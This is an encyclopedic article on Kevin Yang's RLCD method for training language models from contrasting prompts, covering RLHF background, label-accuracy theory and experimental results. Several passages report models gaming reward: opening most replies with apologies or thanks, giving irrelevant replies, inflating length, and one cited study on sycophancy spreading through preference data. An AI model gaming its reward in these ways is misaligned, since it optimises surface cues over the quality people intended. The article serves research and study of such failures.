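# Kevin Yang's work on RLCD and controlled text generation

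## Who Kevin Yang is and what problem RLCD addresses

Kevin Yang is a natural language processing researcher who works mostly on controlled generation, meaning methods that give a language model's text a chosen quality, such as a topic, a tone or the absence of insults. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, know Yang mainly for one paper, *RLCD* (2023), written with Klein and colleagues. The method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, trains a language model to follow principles written in ordinary language (such as "be harmless") without asking people to judge the model's answers. Collecting those judgments is an expensive part of the standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, which is why the paper found readers outside controlled generation.

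The Kevin Yang who worked on RLCD started out in computational chemistry and is therefore easy to confuse with Kevin K. Yang, a different researcher who works on proteins at Microsoft Research. The ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, has an author page for *Kevin Yang* that probably mixes two people as well. Dan Klein of UC Berkeley co-authored ten of the papers on it. *WildSci* (Liu, Nathani and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of science questions and the newest entry, has none of the usual co-authors and lists everyone's affiliation as UC Santa Barbara, so its Kevin Yang is very likely a namesake.

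### From molecules to language

Yang studied computer science and mathematics at MIT from 2015 to 2019 and stayed for a master's degree under Regina Barzilay, according to Yang's *Curriculum Vitae*, which dates from about 2021. The master's thesis, *Are Learned Molecular Representations Ready for Prime Time?*, was about predicting a molecule's properties from its structure. The neural networks in this work treat a molecule as a graph, with atoms as the nodes and bonds as the edges. They repeatedly pass information between neighbours in the graph to build a summary of the whole molecule, then use it to predict a property such as toxicity. Yang was the lead author of a 2019 paper that introduced a new variant of these networks and compared it with older methods on public and industrial data.

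The best-known use of such predictors came a year later in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (*Cell*, 2020), on which Yang was second author after Jonathan Stokes. The team used property predictors to screen drug databases for compounds that might kill bacteria, and found previously unknown antibiotics that worked against strains resistant to common ones.

Another of Yang's projects at MIT resembles RLCD, although it dealt with molecules. The task was to modify a molecule to make it more drug-like while keeping it similar to the original. Good training examples are scarce, so Yang and the MIT group had the model make its own. Yang's Berkeley dissertation, *Controlling Long-Form Large Language Model Outputs* (2023), describes a repeated cycle in which a generating model proposes modified molecules, a separate property predictor filters out the poor ones, and the rest become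 new training targets for the generator. The method beat the previous best results on this task by more than ten percentage points. It also worked for program synthesis, where the filter checks whether a proposed program meets its specification.

When the researchers let the generator train on its own proposals without the filter, performance fell. So at least in those experiments, a model could learn from its own output only if something else sorted the good from the bad. A trained predictor can do this for molecules, but it is much less obvious what should do it for a chatbot's answers to awkward questions. This is roughly the problem RLCD addresses.

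Yang began a doctorate at Berkeley in 2019, advised by Klein, and moved into language research. One side project was a crossword-solving system that placed first against 1,100 top human solvers at the 2021 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament. Yang spent a summer at Microsoft Research in 2021 working on semantic parsing, the translation of a user's sentences into commands that software can carry out, with an emphasis on keeping users' data private. But Yang's main subject was controlled text generation. FUDGE, from 2021, steers a model's text word by word as the model writes, and a series of later systems plan and write long stories. Yuandong Tian, a researcher at Meta, co-wrote several of the story papers, including *DOC* (2022), by Yang, Klein and colleagues. In a speaker's biography, Underline's *Kevin Yang*, Yang mentions working part-time with Tian at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research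 laboratory, during the fourth year of the doctorate. RLCD came out of this arrangement. The paper lists Yang's affiliations as Meta AI and Berkeley, and Tian is the last author.

Yang's dissertation, dated fall 2023, puts RLCD in the same chapter as FUDGE, as two ways to control what a model generates. FUDGE steers the model while it writes, which leaves the model unchanged but adds computation to every answer. RLCD trains the desired behaviour into the model, which takes more computation at the start but lets anyone sample from it in the ordinary way afterwards. In this framing, RLCD is a controlled-generation method that uses tools from alignment research.

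Klein has since founded Scaled Cognition with Dan Roth, a former Microsoft vice president, according to the company's job advertisement, *Research Scientist*. The company builds models that carry out customer-service tasks for large firms. In June 2026 it raised $100 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures, at a valuation that the Wall Street Journal put at $750 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Scaled Cognition nabs $100M to automate high stakes customer interactions* (2026). Scaled Cognition (2026) advertises its model as free of hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models produce. Dina (2026), in *Scaled Cognition raises $100M led by Khosla*, called this a bold claim in a field built on probability. Whether Yang works at the company is unconfirmed. *FACTTRACK* (2024), a paper by Lyu, Yang and colleagues on contradictions in story outlines, still listed Yang at UC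 Berkeley.

### What Yang has said about safety

In the ethics statement of the RLCD paper, Yang and colleagues warn that strong general methods for improving and controlling language models carry a risk of dual use, meaning that people can use the same method for good or bad ends. This concern applies directly to RLCD, which pushes a model towards whatever principle the user writes down, whether good or bad. But they add that harmlessness training could reduce the risks of deploying strong models. They describe their third test task, writing story outlines, as relatively innocuous. They also note that all their experiments were in English and that results could be worse in languages with less data.

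In the dissertation's introduction, Yang writes that language models fresh from their initial training produce biased or toxic text "with alarming frequency", perhaps because their training data contains so much of it, and calls controlled generation necessary for using these models ethically. Yang also expects control to get harder as models become more capable and less interpretable, companies put the strongest ones behind private interfaces that hide their workings from outside researchers, and people ask for more. By 2023 the challenge was to keep thousands of words factually accurate, whereas a few years earlier it had been enough to keep a few dozen words on topic.

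These are concerns about toxic text, misuse and reliability. The main text of the RLCD paper and the dissertation's introduction and conclusion don't discuss catastrophic risk, AI systems escaping human control, or how governments should regulate AI. The dissertation's last chapter is about longer stories, better ways to evaluate them, and consistency of plot. The RLCD paper's funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much AI safety research, but a list of funders is poor evidence of what an author believes, and this one also included Meta, the US military's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation.

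### How people's preferences train a model

RLCD modifies a procedure that starts from a base model, a language model that has so far been trained only to predict text. A base model can write fluently, but it has no particular tendency to be useful or polite. When asked for advice, it may produce more questions of the same kind, or an insult, because these often follow such questions on the internet.

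Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns a base model into an assistant in three steps. The first step is to collect preference pairs. The model writes two answers, $o_1$ and $o_2$, to the same request $p$, and a person marks which is better. People find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one on an absolute scale, and they don't have to write an example answer themselves.

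Next, developers train a preference model on the pairs. This is usually a language model too, adapted so that it reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, the score $r(p, o)$. In the usual formulation the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a person would pick the first answer:

$$P(o_1 \text{ beats } o_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(p,o_1) - r(p,o_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the answers that people chose tend to score higher. The preference model can then score millions of answers that no person has seen.

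In the last step, the language model answers a request, the preference model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the score as a reward, changing the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm, and the one used in the RLCD paper, is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO removes the incentive to change the probability of any piece of text by more than a set fraction in a single update, because large changes based on a few noisy rewards can wreck a model.

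Small steps can still add up to a long journey, and the preference model is reliable only for text that resembles its training pairs. Far from them it may give a high score to something no reader would want. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, so that what the language model actually maximises is, on average,

$$r(p,o) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(o \mid p)}{\pi_0(o \mid p)}$$

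where $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage of training, $\pi$ is the model now, and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the model has become ten times as likely to give a certain answer as it was at the start, that answer loses about $2.3\beta$ of its reward. It had better be a good answer.

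### Why people look for substitutes for human labels

The second and third steps depend on the labels from the first. If the labels are poor, the preference model learns the wrong preferences, and PPO then trains the language model to satisfy them.

Yang and colleagues say they want to do without human labels because good ones are slow and expensive to collect at scale. Their harmlessness and helpfulness tasks each used slightly more than 40,000 conversations, and RLHF would need a human judgment on a pair of answers for each conversation. To evaluate their finished models, they asked people to compare only 200 examples per match-up, and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, compare 1,000.

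The quality of human labels is another problem. Yang moved story annotation from Amazon's Mechanical Turk to Surge AI, a specialist firm, after seeing better work from Surge, and he notes that even expert readers may disagree about which of two open-ended texts is better. Labels also do not transfer well. Judgments about rudeness are of little use for teaching a model to write a story outline, so a developer who wants a new quality has to pay for new judgments. Two families of methods that predate RLCD try to get around this by having a language model supply the training signal.

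Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the three steps of RLHF but replaces the human labeller with a language model. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a language model, often the same one, reads both along with an instruction such as to choose the less harmful response. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label. This costs less than human labelling, but the labelling model has to be good at comparing answers. The comparison is hard because both answers come from the same model and prompt, so they are often about equally good or bad. A weak model's labels for such pairs are close to random, and the preference model is then trained on them.

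Context distillation removes the judging step. A developer adds text to the request that encourages good behaviour, such as a note that the assistant is harmless, and collects the answer. The model then trains to give that answer without the note. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, so it needs no pairs of answers, preference model or reinforcement learning. The added text moves the answers in a direction the developer chose, rather than leaving the difference to chance. But if the prompted answer is mediocre, the model learns to imitate it, because nothing in the data shows what to avoid. Several groups had already found that training on comparisons could improve substantially on imitation alone.

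RLCD combines the two. It generates the answers in each pair from opposite prompts and labels them according to those prompts, so no human or model has to judge them. RLCD can beat RLAIF only if a language model is better at writing a good and a bad answer on request than at telling two similar answers apart.

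## How RLCD makes and labels its training pairs

RLCD changes only how RLHF gets its preference pairs. It starts with a base model and a set of conversations that end where the assistant should reply. In an example from Yang and colleagues' conference slides, a user complains, "Joe is so annoying." RLCD makes two prompts from this conversation. The positive prompt asks for a harmless reply, and the model offers sympathy and suggests that Joe may just be having a bad day. The negative prompt asks for a harmful reply, and the model swears about Joe. RLCD stores the two replies as a preference pair and labels the sympathetic one as better.

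Once there are tens of thousands of pairs, training continues as in RLHF, and the preference model also starts from the same base model. Yang and colleagues tried PPO runs of 20 to 80 steps, with 512 answers per step and several strengths of drift penalty. They chose the settings without human judgment, keeping those whose answers scored highest with RLCD's own preference model. Too many steps made performance worse.

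Because nothing checks the labels, some are plainly wrong. In one randomly selected example, a user wanted more ideas for nacho chips. The prompt for a helpful answer produced "What is your purpose?", while the prompt for an unhelpful one produced a response suggesting nacho chips. RLCD labeled the first response as better. The method can work despite such errors only if most labels are right.

### Writing the two prompts

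In the transcripts, "Assistant:" comes before each assistant turn. For most tasks, RLCD adds a short description in parentheses just before the last colon, after which the new answer begins. For story outlines, it supplies the answer's opening words instead.

| Task | Positive prompt | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, main version | (harmless, helpful response) | (harmful, unhelpful response) |
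| Harmlessness, narrow version | (harmless response) | (harmful response) |
| Helpfulness | (giving a helpful response) | (giving an unhelpful response) |
| Story outlines | Here is a possible outline with some interesting twists and turns: | Here is a very generic outline: |

The main harmlessness task has 16 such pairs, one for each scoring instruction in Constitutional AI, and RLCD picks one at random for each conversation. Another of the 16 contrasts "(simulating a very kind person)" with "(simulating a really evil person)". The helpfulness task has one pair, and the outlining task has three.

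In the positive prompt, RLCD marks the assistant's last turn "(harmless response)" and its earlier turns "(harmful response)". The negative prompt swaps the two descriptions. Yang and colleagues did this to increase the contrast between the two answers. A base model tends to continue a text in the style in which it began, so marking the earlier turns as a different kind of reply presumably helps.

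Yang and his coauthors give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce text with the desired quality, and the two prompts should otherwise look as similar as possible. In their experience, the second rule often needs more attention because RLCD is sensitive to very small cues.

The similarity matters because nothing tells the preference model which difference the developer had in mind. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what training on such pairs rewards. Their subject is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate preference model or reinforcement learning. They show that DPO in effect rewards an answer for being likelier among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. RLCD's preference model fits the same kind of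 formula to its pairs, so with unlimited data it would arrive at the same reward, up to a constant that makes no difference:

$$r(p,o) = \log \frac{\pi_0(o \mid p_+)}{\pi_0(o \mid p_-)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the positive and negative prompts. The expression has no term for harmlessness, so an answer that is ten times as likely under the positive prompt as under the negative one scores about 2.3, whatever the reason for the difference.

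When Yang and colleagues used prompts that often mentioned politeness, the trained model soon began most of its replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which was an easy way to earn reward. They removed many of the mentions, although they grant that the habit does make replies trivially more harmless. With the narrow prompts, which ask only for harmlessness, the model often gave irrelevant replies, which are rarely harmful.

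Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put a number on this problem for a related method, which pairs a larger model's answer with a smaller model's and always marks the larger model's as better. Suppose that some surface feature, such as a bulleted list, appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and a share $p_r$ of the rejected ones. Anyone who guessed the labels from this feature alone would be right with probability

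$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 60% of the chosen answers open with "Sorry" and 20% of the rejected ones do, a model can get 70% of the labels right from that word alone. More data doesn't help, because every batch has the same bias. When Curci and colleagues trained a small model with DPO on pairs from many models, ranked by a judge, its average benchmark score rose by 4.8 points. When the pairs came from a fixed set of two models, the score fell by 0.14 points on average. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that such pairs can pass on a habit of agreeing with the user even when their subject matter is neutral.

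These studies contrast two models, while RLCD contrasts two prompts to the same model, which should remove many accidental differences in style. But RLCD's prompts vary as little from pair to pair as the models did in those studies, particularly for helpfulness, where every pair in the dataset comes from the same two phrases.

### The difference from RLAIF and context distillation

A conversation in the RLCD paper shows how its training pairs differ from RLAIF's. The user had asked how to ruin someone's reputation, the assistant had suggested forging a document, and the user now wanted to make an ugly accusation. RLAIF sampled two answers to the same prompt, one recommending a tweet and the other a vaguer accusation. Both helped the user do something unethical, and it is unclear which is worse, but the labelling model gave the second a 58% chance of being better. That preference looks weak,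 but it was stronger than about 60% of RLAIF's labels in that setting. RLCD's negative prompt produced encouragement and a reminder that the internet never forgets, while its positive prompt produced a warning that the claim was probably false and could end up in court.

RLCD differs from RLAIF in how it generates answers and how it labels them. Its labels are binary, whereas RLAIF's are probabilities such as 0.58. Because RLCD doesn't need a model to compare the answers, it uses somewhat less computation and doesn't have to fit two long answers into a model's input at once.

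Context distillation would use only the positive prompt and train the model to imitate the warning about court.

The argument that RLCD should do better than both has four premises:

1. The prompts shift the answers in the wanted direction.
2. Pairs that lie further apart get more accurate labels.
3. The gain in accuracy is worth the loss of close pairs, which would be more informative if someone could label them correctly.
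4. The bad answer adds a signal that the good answer alone does not contain.

### How often the labels are right

Yang and colleagues offer a simplified theory to support the claims about accuracy. In it, each answer has a true quality, expressed as a single number, and the quality of answers to any one prompt is normally distributed with variance 1. The RLAIF labeller estimates each answer's quality with a random error, also normal with variance 1, and picks the answer with the higher estimate.

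The labeller prefers the worse answer only if its errors favour that answer and exceed the true difference in quality. Errors favour the worse answer half the time, and they exceed the true difference half the time because both have the same spread. So a quarter of the labels are wrong and 75% are right. If the two answers differ in quality by at most 0.2, the errors usually exceed the difference, and only 52.8% of the labels are right.

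RLCD has no labeller, so its accuracy depends on the gap $d$ between the average quality of answers to the positive prompt and the average for the negative prompt. The difference within a pair is then normal with mean $d$ and variance 2, and the label is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With no gap this is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is 98%.

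It is less obvious that RLCD can also do better on the close pairs. If the two answers differ in quality by $x$, the odds that the positive prompt produced the better one are $e^{xd}$ to 1. In pairs that differ by at most 0.2 the difference averages about 0.1, so the accuracy is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.1d}}$$

which is 57.4% for a gap of 3. Such pairs also become rare. They make up about 11% of RLAIF's pairs under these assumptions, and about 1% of RLCD's.

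Under the paper's assumptions, RLCD's labels become more accurate than RLAIF's overall once the gap $d$ passes about 0.95, and more accurate on the close pairs once it passes about 1.1. The paper doesn't calculate these thresholds itself.

Yang and colleagues also measured the accuracy, using a separate reward model that they had trained on human preferences about similar conversations and used only for evaluation. The answers came from the 7-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, Meta's family of base models. The last column below, which is not in the paper, gives the gap at which the theory would predict RLCD's measured accuracy.

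| Task and model | RLAIF labels correct | RLCD labels correct | Implied gap $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 44% | 54% | 0.14 |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 46% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 56% | 68% | 0.66 |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 66% | 74% | 0.91 |

RLCD's labels beat chance in all four settings, so the prompts shift the answers in the wanted direction, but not far. Every implied gap is below 0.95, so a labeller as good as the theory assumes would have beaten RLCD each time.

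RLCD did better because RLAIF's labeller was much less accurate than the theory assumes. The theory assumes errors with a standard deviation of 1, but RLAIF's results on helpfulness imply about 5.2 for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger one. On harmlessness RLAIF did worse than chance, which random errors can't explain, so something must have pushed the labeller towards the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the worse one. They also point out that several of the scoring instructions ask for helpfulness too, which can conflict with harmlessness.

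If RLCD's advantage comes from the weakness of the labeller, it should shrink as models improve. With the larger model, the advantage fell from 12 points to 8 on helpfulness but grew from 10 to 14 on harmlessness, perhaps because even that model was still very poor at judging harm. Yang and colleagues propose using less sharply contrasting prompts for larger models, so that the pairs don't become trivially easy. This seems premature when the labels are right 60% to 74% of the time.

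These numbers all come from an imperfect judge, whose random mistakes would pull every measurement towards 50%. Suppose the judge has a 75% chance of being right about any given pair. A measured accuracy of 68% would then mean a true accuracy of 86% and a gap of about 1.5, well past the break-even point. For harmlessness with the smaller model, the correction would only raise accuracy from 54% to 58%.

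That 54% is the most worrying figure in the table. By Curci and colleagues' formula, a verbal habit that is just 8 percentage points more common after the positive prompt would predict the labels as well as harmlessness does. A preference model trained on such pairs could plausibly learn to reward a habit such as saying "Sorry".

### Whether RLCD loses anything by avoiding close pairs

A classifier usually learns most from examples near the boundary between its classes, but RLCD deliberately produces fewer of them. Yang and colleagues argue that a pair near the boundary may be worse than no pair if its label is unreliable.

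Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tested the value of close pairs. They divided a large preference dataset into three groups by the difference between the two answers' ratings, and trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Closer pairs gave worse results. But when the researchers used DPO on the clear pairs and then trained the model to imitate the better answer in roughly the closest tenth, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, rose to 14.4%, against 9.4% for ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO did better on Arena-Hard, a similar test. Using imitation for the closest half of the data cut the AlpacaEval win rate to 3.8%, about where it had been before any preference training.

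This only partly supports RLCD's choice. Pang and colleagues blame the damage on a known fault of DPO, which can make both answers less likely when they are very similar. RLCD's preference model only scores text, so it can't fail in this way. The close pairs helped by supplying good answers to imitate, so their benefit is weak evidence about whether the comparisons themselves were useful.

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google researchers, comes closer to RLCD's own procedure because it trains separate reward models. The researchers generated pairs with a much stronger model, PaLM 2-L, and tested how well the reward models predicted the preferences in three existing datasets. With synthetic data alone, RLCD's pairs beat RLAIF's in all twelve combinations of reward model and dataset, by about 2 to 11 points. So the trade seems worthwhile even when the labeller is far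 better than LLaMA-7B.

Shen and colleagues also identify a problem that the theory of label accuracy doesn't cover. RLAIF's preference model trains on answers like those the language model normally writes, while RLCD's preference model trains on answers to modified prompts and then has to score ordinary ones during PPO. The better answers in RLCD's pairs also tend to be longer, so length is another surface feature the preference model can learn. Shen and colleagues' method, RMBoost, has a language model write one answer normally and then write a better or worse version of it. It beat RLCD in most of their comparisons, though usually by a small margin.

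### What the bad answers add

Context distillation gets by without bad answers, so RLCD has to gain something from them to justify the extra work. In an ideal case it is possible to say what. If the preference model learned the log ratio above perfectly, and PPO then found the best balance between reward and drift, the trained model would answer with probability

$$\pi(o \mid p) \propto \pi_0(o \mid p)\left(\frac{\pi_0(o \mid p_+)}{\pi_0(o \mid p_-)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

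where $\beta$ is the cost of drift. Replace the negative prompt with the plain request and set $\beta$ to 1, and the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_0(o \mid p_+)$, the behaviour that context distillation imitates. A real negative prompt also pushes the model away from the answers it makes likely, and a smaller $\beta$ pushes the model further than the positive prompt alone would take it. Pan and colleagues derived the same formula for DPO. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but it shows how the bad answers could matter.

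Experiments by Pan and colleagues suggest that the quality of the rejected answers matters rather little in practice. When they improved the chosen answers and held the gap between chosen and rejected ones roughly constant, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When they kept the chosen answers identical and widened the gap by using worse rejected ones, it rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. If the same holds for RLCD, the negative prompt contributes little beyond a minimum of contrast, and developers would gain more by getting better answers from the positive prompt.

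Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) make the best case for including bad answers in the training pairs in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained Llama models on pairs in which even the better answer came from a weaker model. Imitating the better answers lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. The effect was larger in a toy experiment with a model that normally wrote about six bold section headings per answer. In each training pair, an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two. Imitating the three-heading answers lowered the model's average to 4.4, while DPO raised it to 81, with nearly every word turned into a heading. With DPO, the model had learned from the difference between the answers to write more headings, and it went far beyond its examples. RLCD needs this effect, but it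 can also produce a model that apologises all the time.

Others have found the same pattern. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training Qwen3-8B to imitate the better answers lowered its average question-answering score from 50.7 to 48.5, while preference training on the same pairs improved performance. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, says that further imitation of a stronger model's reasoning did harm until the developers paired the same texts with worse ones and trained on the contrast.

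Geng and colleagues found that performance rose with the gap in quality up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale and then levelled off. This could reconcile their results with those of Pan and colleagues, who may have been widening gaps that were already wide enough. RLCD's gaps appear to be modest, so making its rejected answers worse may still help. The two studies disagree more about the chosen answers. Geng and colleagues saw little benefit from making these better than the trained model's own, whereas Pan and colleagues saw a large benefit, mostly on AlpacaEval.

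However, both studies used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers. With PPO, the model keeps writing new answers and the preference model scores them, so the quality of the original chosen answers should limit the trained model less.

Yang and colleagues' evidence on this point comes from a version of RLAIF that used RLCD's positive prompt for both answers. It did no better against RLCD than ordinary RLAIF, and they conclude that the contrast between the prompts is what matters. But this version also kept RLAIF's unreliable labeller, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the bad answers from that of the better labels. A cleaner test would pair answers to the positive prompt with answers to the unmodified request, keep the automatic labels and PPO, and measure how much performance drops.

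## What the experiments on RLCD found

Yang and colleagues experimented in 2023 on Meta's LLaMA models, which are far weaker than the models in wide use today. They always trained the 7-billion-parameter version, using RLCD, RLAIF or context distillation, on data written by either that same model or the 30-billion-parameter one. For RLAIF, the model that wrote each pair of responses also labelled which was better.

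The harmlessness and helpfulness prompts came from conversations that Anthropic had published. Many of the harmlessness prompts contain insults or requests for help with something illegal. The outlining prompts were story premises from the internet. For each comparison of two methods, people rated 200 pairs of answers on an eight-point scale. The researchers converted these ratings so that the two methods' scores add up to 9, with a tie giving each 4.5. GPT-4 compared 1,000 pairs and chose the better answer in each. Since a model can avoid harm by never saying anything useful, the judges also rated the answers to harmlessness prompts for helpfulness.

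### RLCD against RLAIF and context distillation

The table compares RLCD with RLAIF. The human columns give RLCD's score first, and the GPT-4 columns give the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred RLCD.

| Quality judged | People, 7B pairs | People, 30B pairs | GPT-4, 7B pairs | GPT-4, 30B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 to 3.38 | 4.71 to 4.29 | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | 4.64 to 4.36 | 4.50 to 4.50 | 71.0% | 55.3% |
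| Helpfulness | 5.88 to 3.12 | 4.51 to 4.49 | 85.4% | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 to 3.03 | 4.76 to 4.24 | 78.5% | 35.9% |

When the 7B model wrote the pairs, RLCD easily beat RLAIF on all three tasks. When the 30B model wrote them, people scored the two methods nearly level, and GPT-4 preferred RLAIF on helpfulness (52.2%) and outlines (64.1%). With 1,000 comparisons, chance can move these percentages by about 3 points either way, so GPT-4 showed a clear preference only on outlines. People slightly preferred RLCD's outlines, and they agreed with GPT-4 only 59% of the time on the outlines both had judged, so it is hard to say which method was better.

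RLAIF caught up partly because a larger model is a better labeller, but RLCD also seems to have got worse. Both versions of RLCD were compared with the same untrained LLaMA-7B. GPT-4 preferred RLCD's helpful answers 90.7% of the time with 7B pairs and 81.3% with 30B pairs. For outlines, the figure fell from 76.0% to 55.7%, and people's scores fell from 6.02 to 5.03. This is surprising, because the 30B model's pairs had more accurate labels, at least on the two tasks where Yang and colleagues measured this. Perhaps the pairs had become too easy for the model to learn much from, as Yang and colleagues feared might happen with larger models.

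Context distillation did badly on helpfulness and outlines. On harmlessness with 7B data, however, people scored it about the same as RLCD, at 4.49 to 4.51, though GPT-4 preferred RLCD 69.7% of the time. The distilled model's replies to these prompts averaged only 27 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), against 67 for RLCD, which may have helped its score because very short replies are less likely to include something offensive. Still, RLCD is much more complicated than context distillation, and in this setting human judges rated it almost no better on the quality most relevant to safety.

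### What produced the advantage

Yang and colleagues tested several explanations by changing one part of the procedure at a time. The most informative test kept RLCD's pairs but had the language model relabel them with RLAIF's scoring instructions. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred ordinary RLCD to the relabelled version 86.0% of the time on harmlessness, 86.3% on helpfulness and 88.8% on outlines. With the 30B model, these figures fell to 54.6%, 47.3% and 36.4%.

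These numbers are close to RLCD's results against RLAIF, especially for helpfulness (85.4% and 47.8%). This suggests that RLCD's contrasting pairs were little better than ordinary ones once a model had relabelled them, and that most of the advantage at 7B came from the automatic labels. The inference is indirect, because no experiment compared the relabelled version with RLAIF. But it fits the finding that using the positive prompt for both answers did not help RLAIF. RLCD still won against that version 81.2% of the time on harmlessness and 89.9% on helpfulness.

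Another possible explanation for RLCD's advantage was that many of RLAIF's labels are close to one half and so provide little training signal for the preference model. Yang and colleagues rounded RLAIF's labels to 0 or 1, and RLCD still won 85.3% of the time on harmlessness and 87.5% on helpfulness. They also replaced a fifth of each method's pairs with human-labelled ones, and RLCD's win rate fell to 68.9% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness. A developer who can afford even a modest number of human labels therefore has less to gain from RLCD.

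RLAIF's labeller also improves if its prompt includes a few worked examples, as in Anthropic's original work. Yang and colleagues tested this on harmlessness and found that it hardly helped with the 7B model. With the 30B model, GPT-4 rated the resulting assistant more harmless than RLCD's (57.9% to 42.1%) but less helpful (43.1% to 56.9%). The assistant mostly gave one reply, an apology followed by an offer to ask some questions, even to a user who had only mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta.

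RLCD had a milder form of the same problem. In a sample of its harmlessness answers, 42.5% of two-word sequences were distinct when the 7B model generated the training pairs, compared with 77.2% for RLAIF. Yang and colleagues attributed this to repetitive wording in refusals, many of which were appropriate. The difference almost disappeared when the 30B model generated the pairs.

They also checked the preference models directly, on 2,000 pairs of answers that people had labelled.

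| Task and model that wrote the pairs | RLAIF agreement with people | RLCD agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 35.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 45.7% | 55.9% |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 66.2% | 66.7% |

RLCD scored highest in every comparison, but its harmlessness scores were poor. At 7B, its preference model was barely more accurate than chance. RLAIF's was right only 35.6% of the time, so reversing its judgments would have given 64.4% accuracy, well above RLCD's. RLAIF's preference model had therefore learned a real signal about harm but applied it in reverse, an error that a few hundred human labels would have exposed.

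It is also strange that these preference models helped at all. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, gave LLaMA-7B an average harmlessness score of 0.26 before this training, 1.11 after RLAIF with the backwards preference model, and 1.43 after RLCD. Yang and colleagues note that the human labels may contain errors too. A preference model's agreement with people on a fixed set of answers seems to be a weak guide to the results of training with it.

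For helpfulness, RLCD's preference model was only about 4 points more accurate than RLAIF's when the training pairs came from a 7B model, yet GPT-4 preferred RLCD's assistant to RLAIF's 85.4% of the time. Something other than the gain in accuracy must have made the answers so much more appealing.

### The length objection

Length is one possible explanation. With 7B pairs, RLCD's answers to helpfulness prompts averaged 118 tokens, compared with about 35 for RLAIF and 79 for the untrained model. Asked what Thomas Edison invented, the RLAIF model answered that he was an American inventor and businessman. RLCD's answer ran to over 100 words, listing the phonograph and the motion picture camera and mentioning the light bulb several times. The longer answer is clearly better, but extra words don't always help. RLCD's directions to New York's Gershwin Theatre, which is on 51st Street, put the theatre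 at 47th Street and then its entrance at 50th.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, investigated how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from longer responses. One of their three datasets was RLCD's helpfulness pairs. They started from a version of LLaMA-7B that could already follow instructions, trained a preference model on the pairs and ran PPO, which raised the average response length from 59 tokens to 94.

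To separate length from everything else, they sorted answers from before and after PPO into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards only within each group:

$$\text{gain not due to length} = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

Here $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in group $b$, and $w_b$ is the share of all answers that fall in it. If PPO had made the answers longer but no better for their length, this sum would be zero. For RLCD's data it was 0.25 out of a total gain of 0.94, so only about 27% of the improvement was independent of length.

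Singhal and colleagues then threw away the preference model and rewarded length alone. For an answer of $\ell$ tokens, the reward was

$$1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{120} - 1\right|$$

which is highest at 120 tokens and ignores what the answer says. A panel of simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, preferred the resulting model to the starting one 64% of the time. With the reward learned from RLCD's pairs, the figure was 63%. On this test, 40,000 preference pairs were worth no more than a word count.

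The length bias starts in the data, where the longer answer was preferred in 63.1% of RLCD's pairs, a higher share than in either of the other datasets. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, but the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The same treatment removed the correlation on the other two datasets. RLCD's two helpfulness prompts probably produce other differences that correlate with length, such as level of detail.

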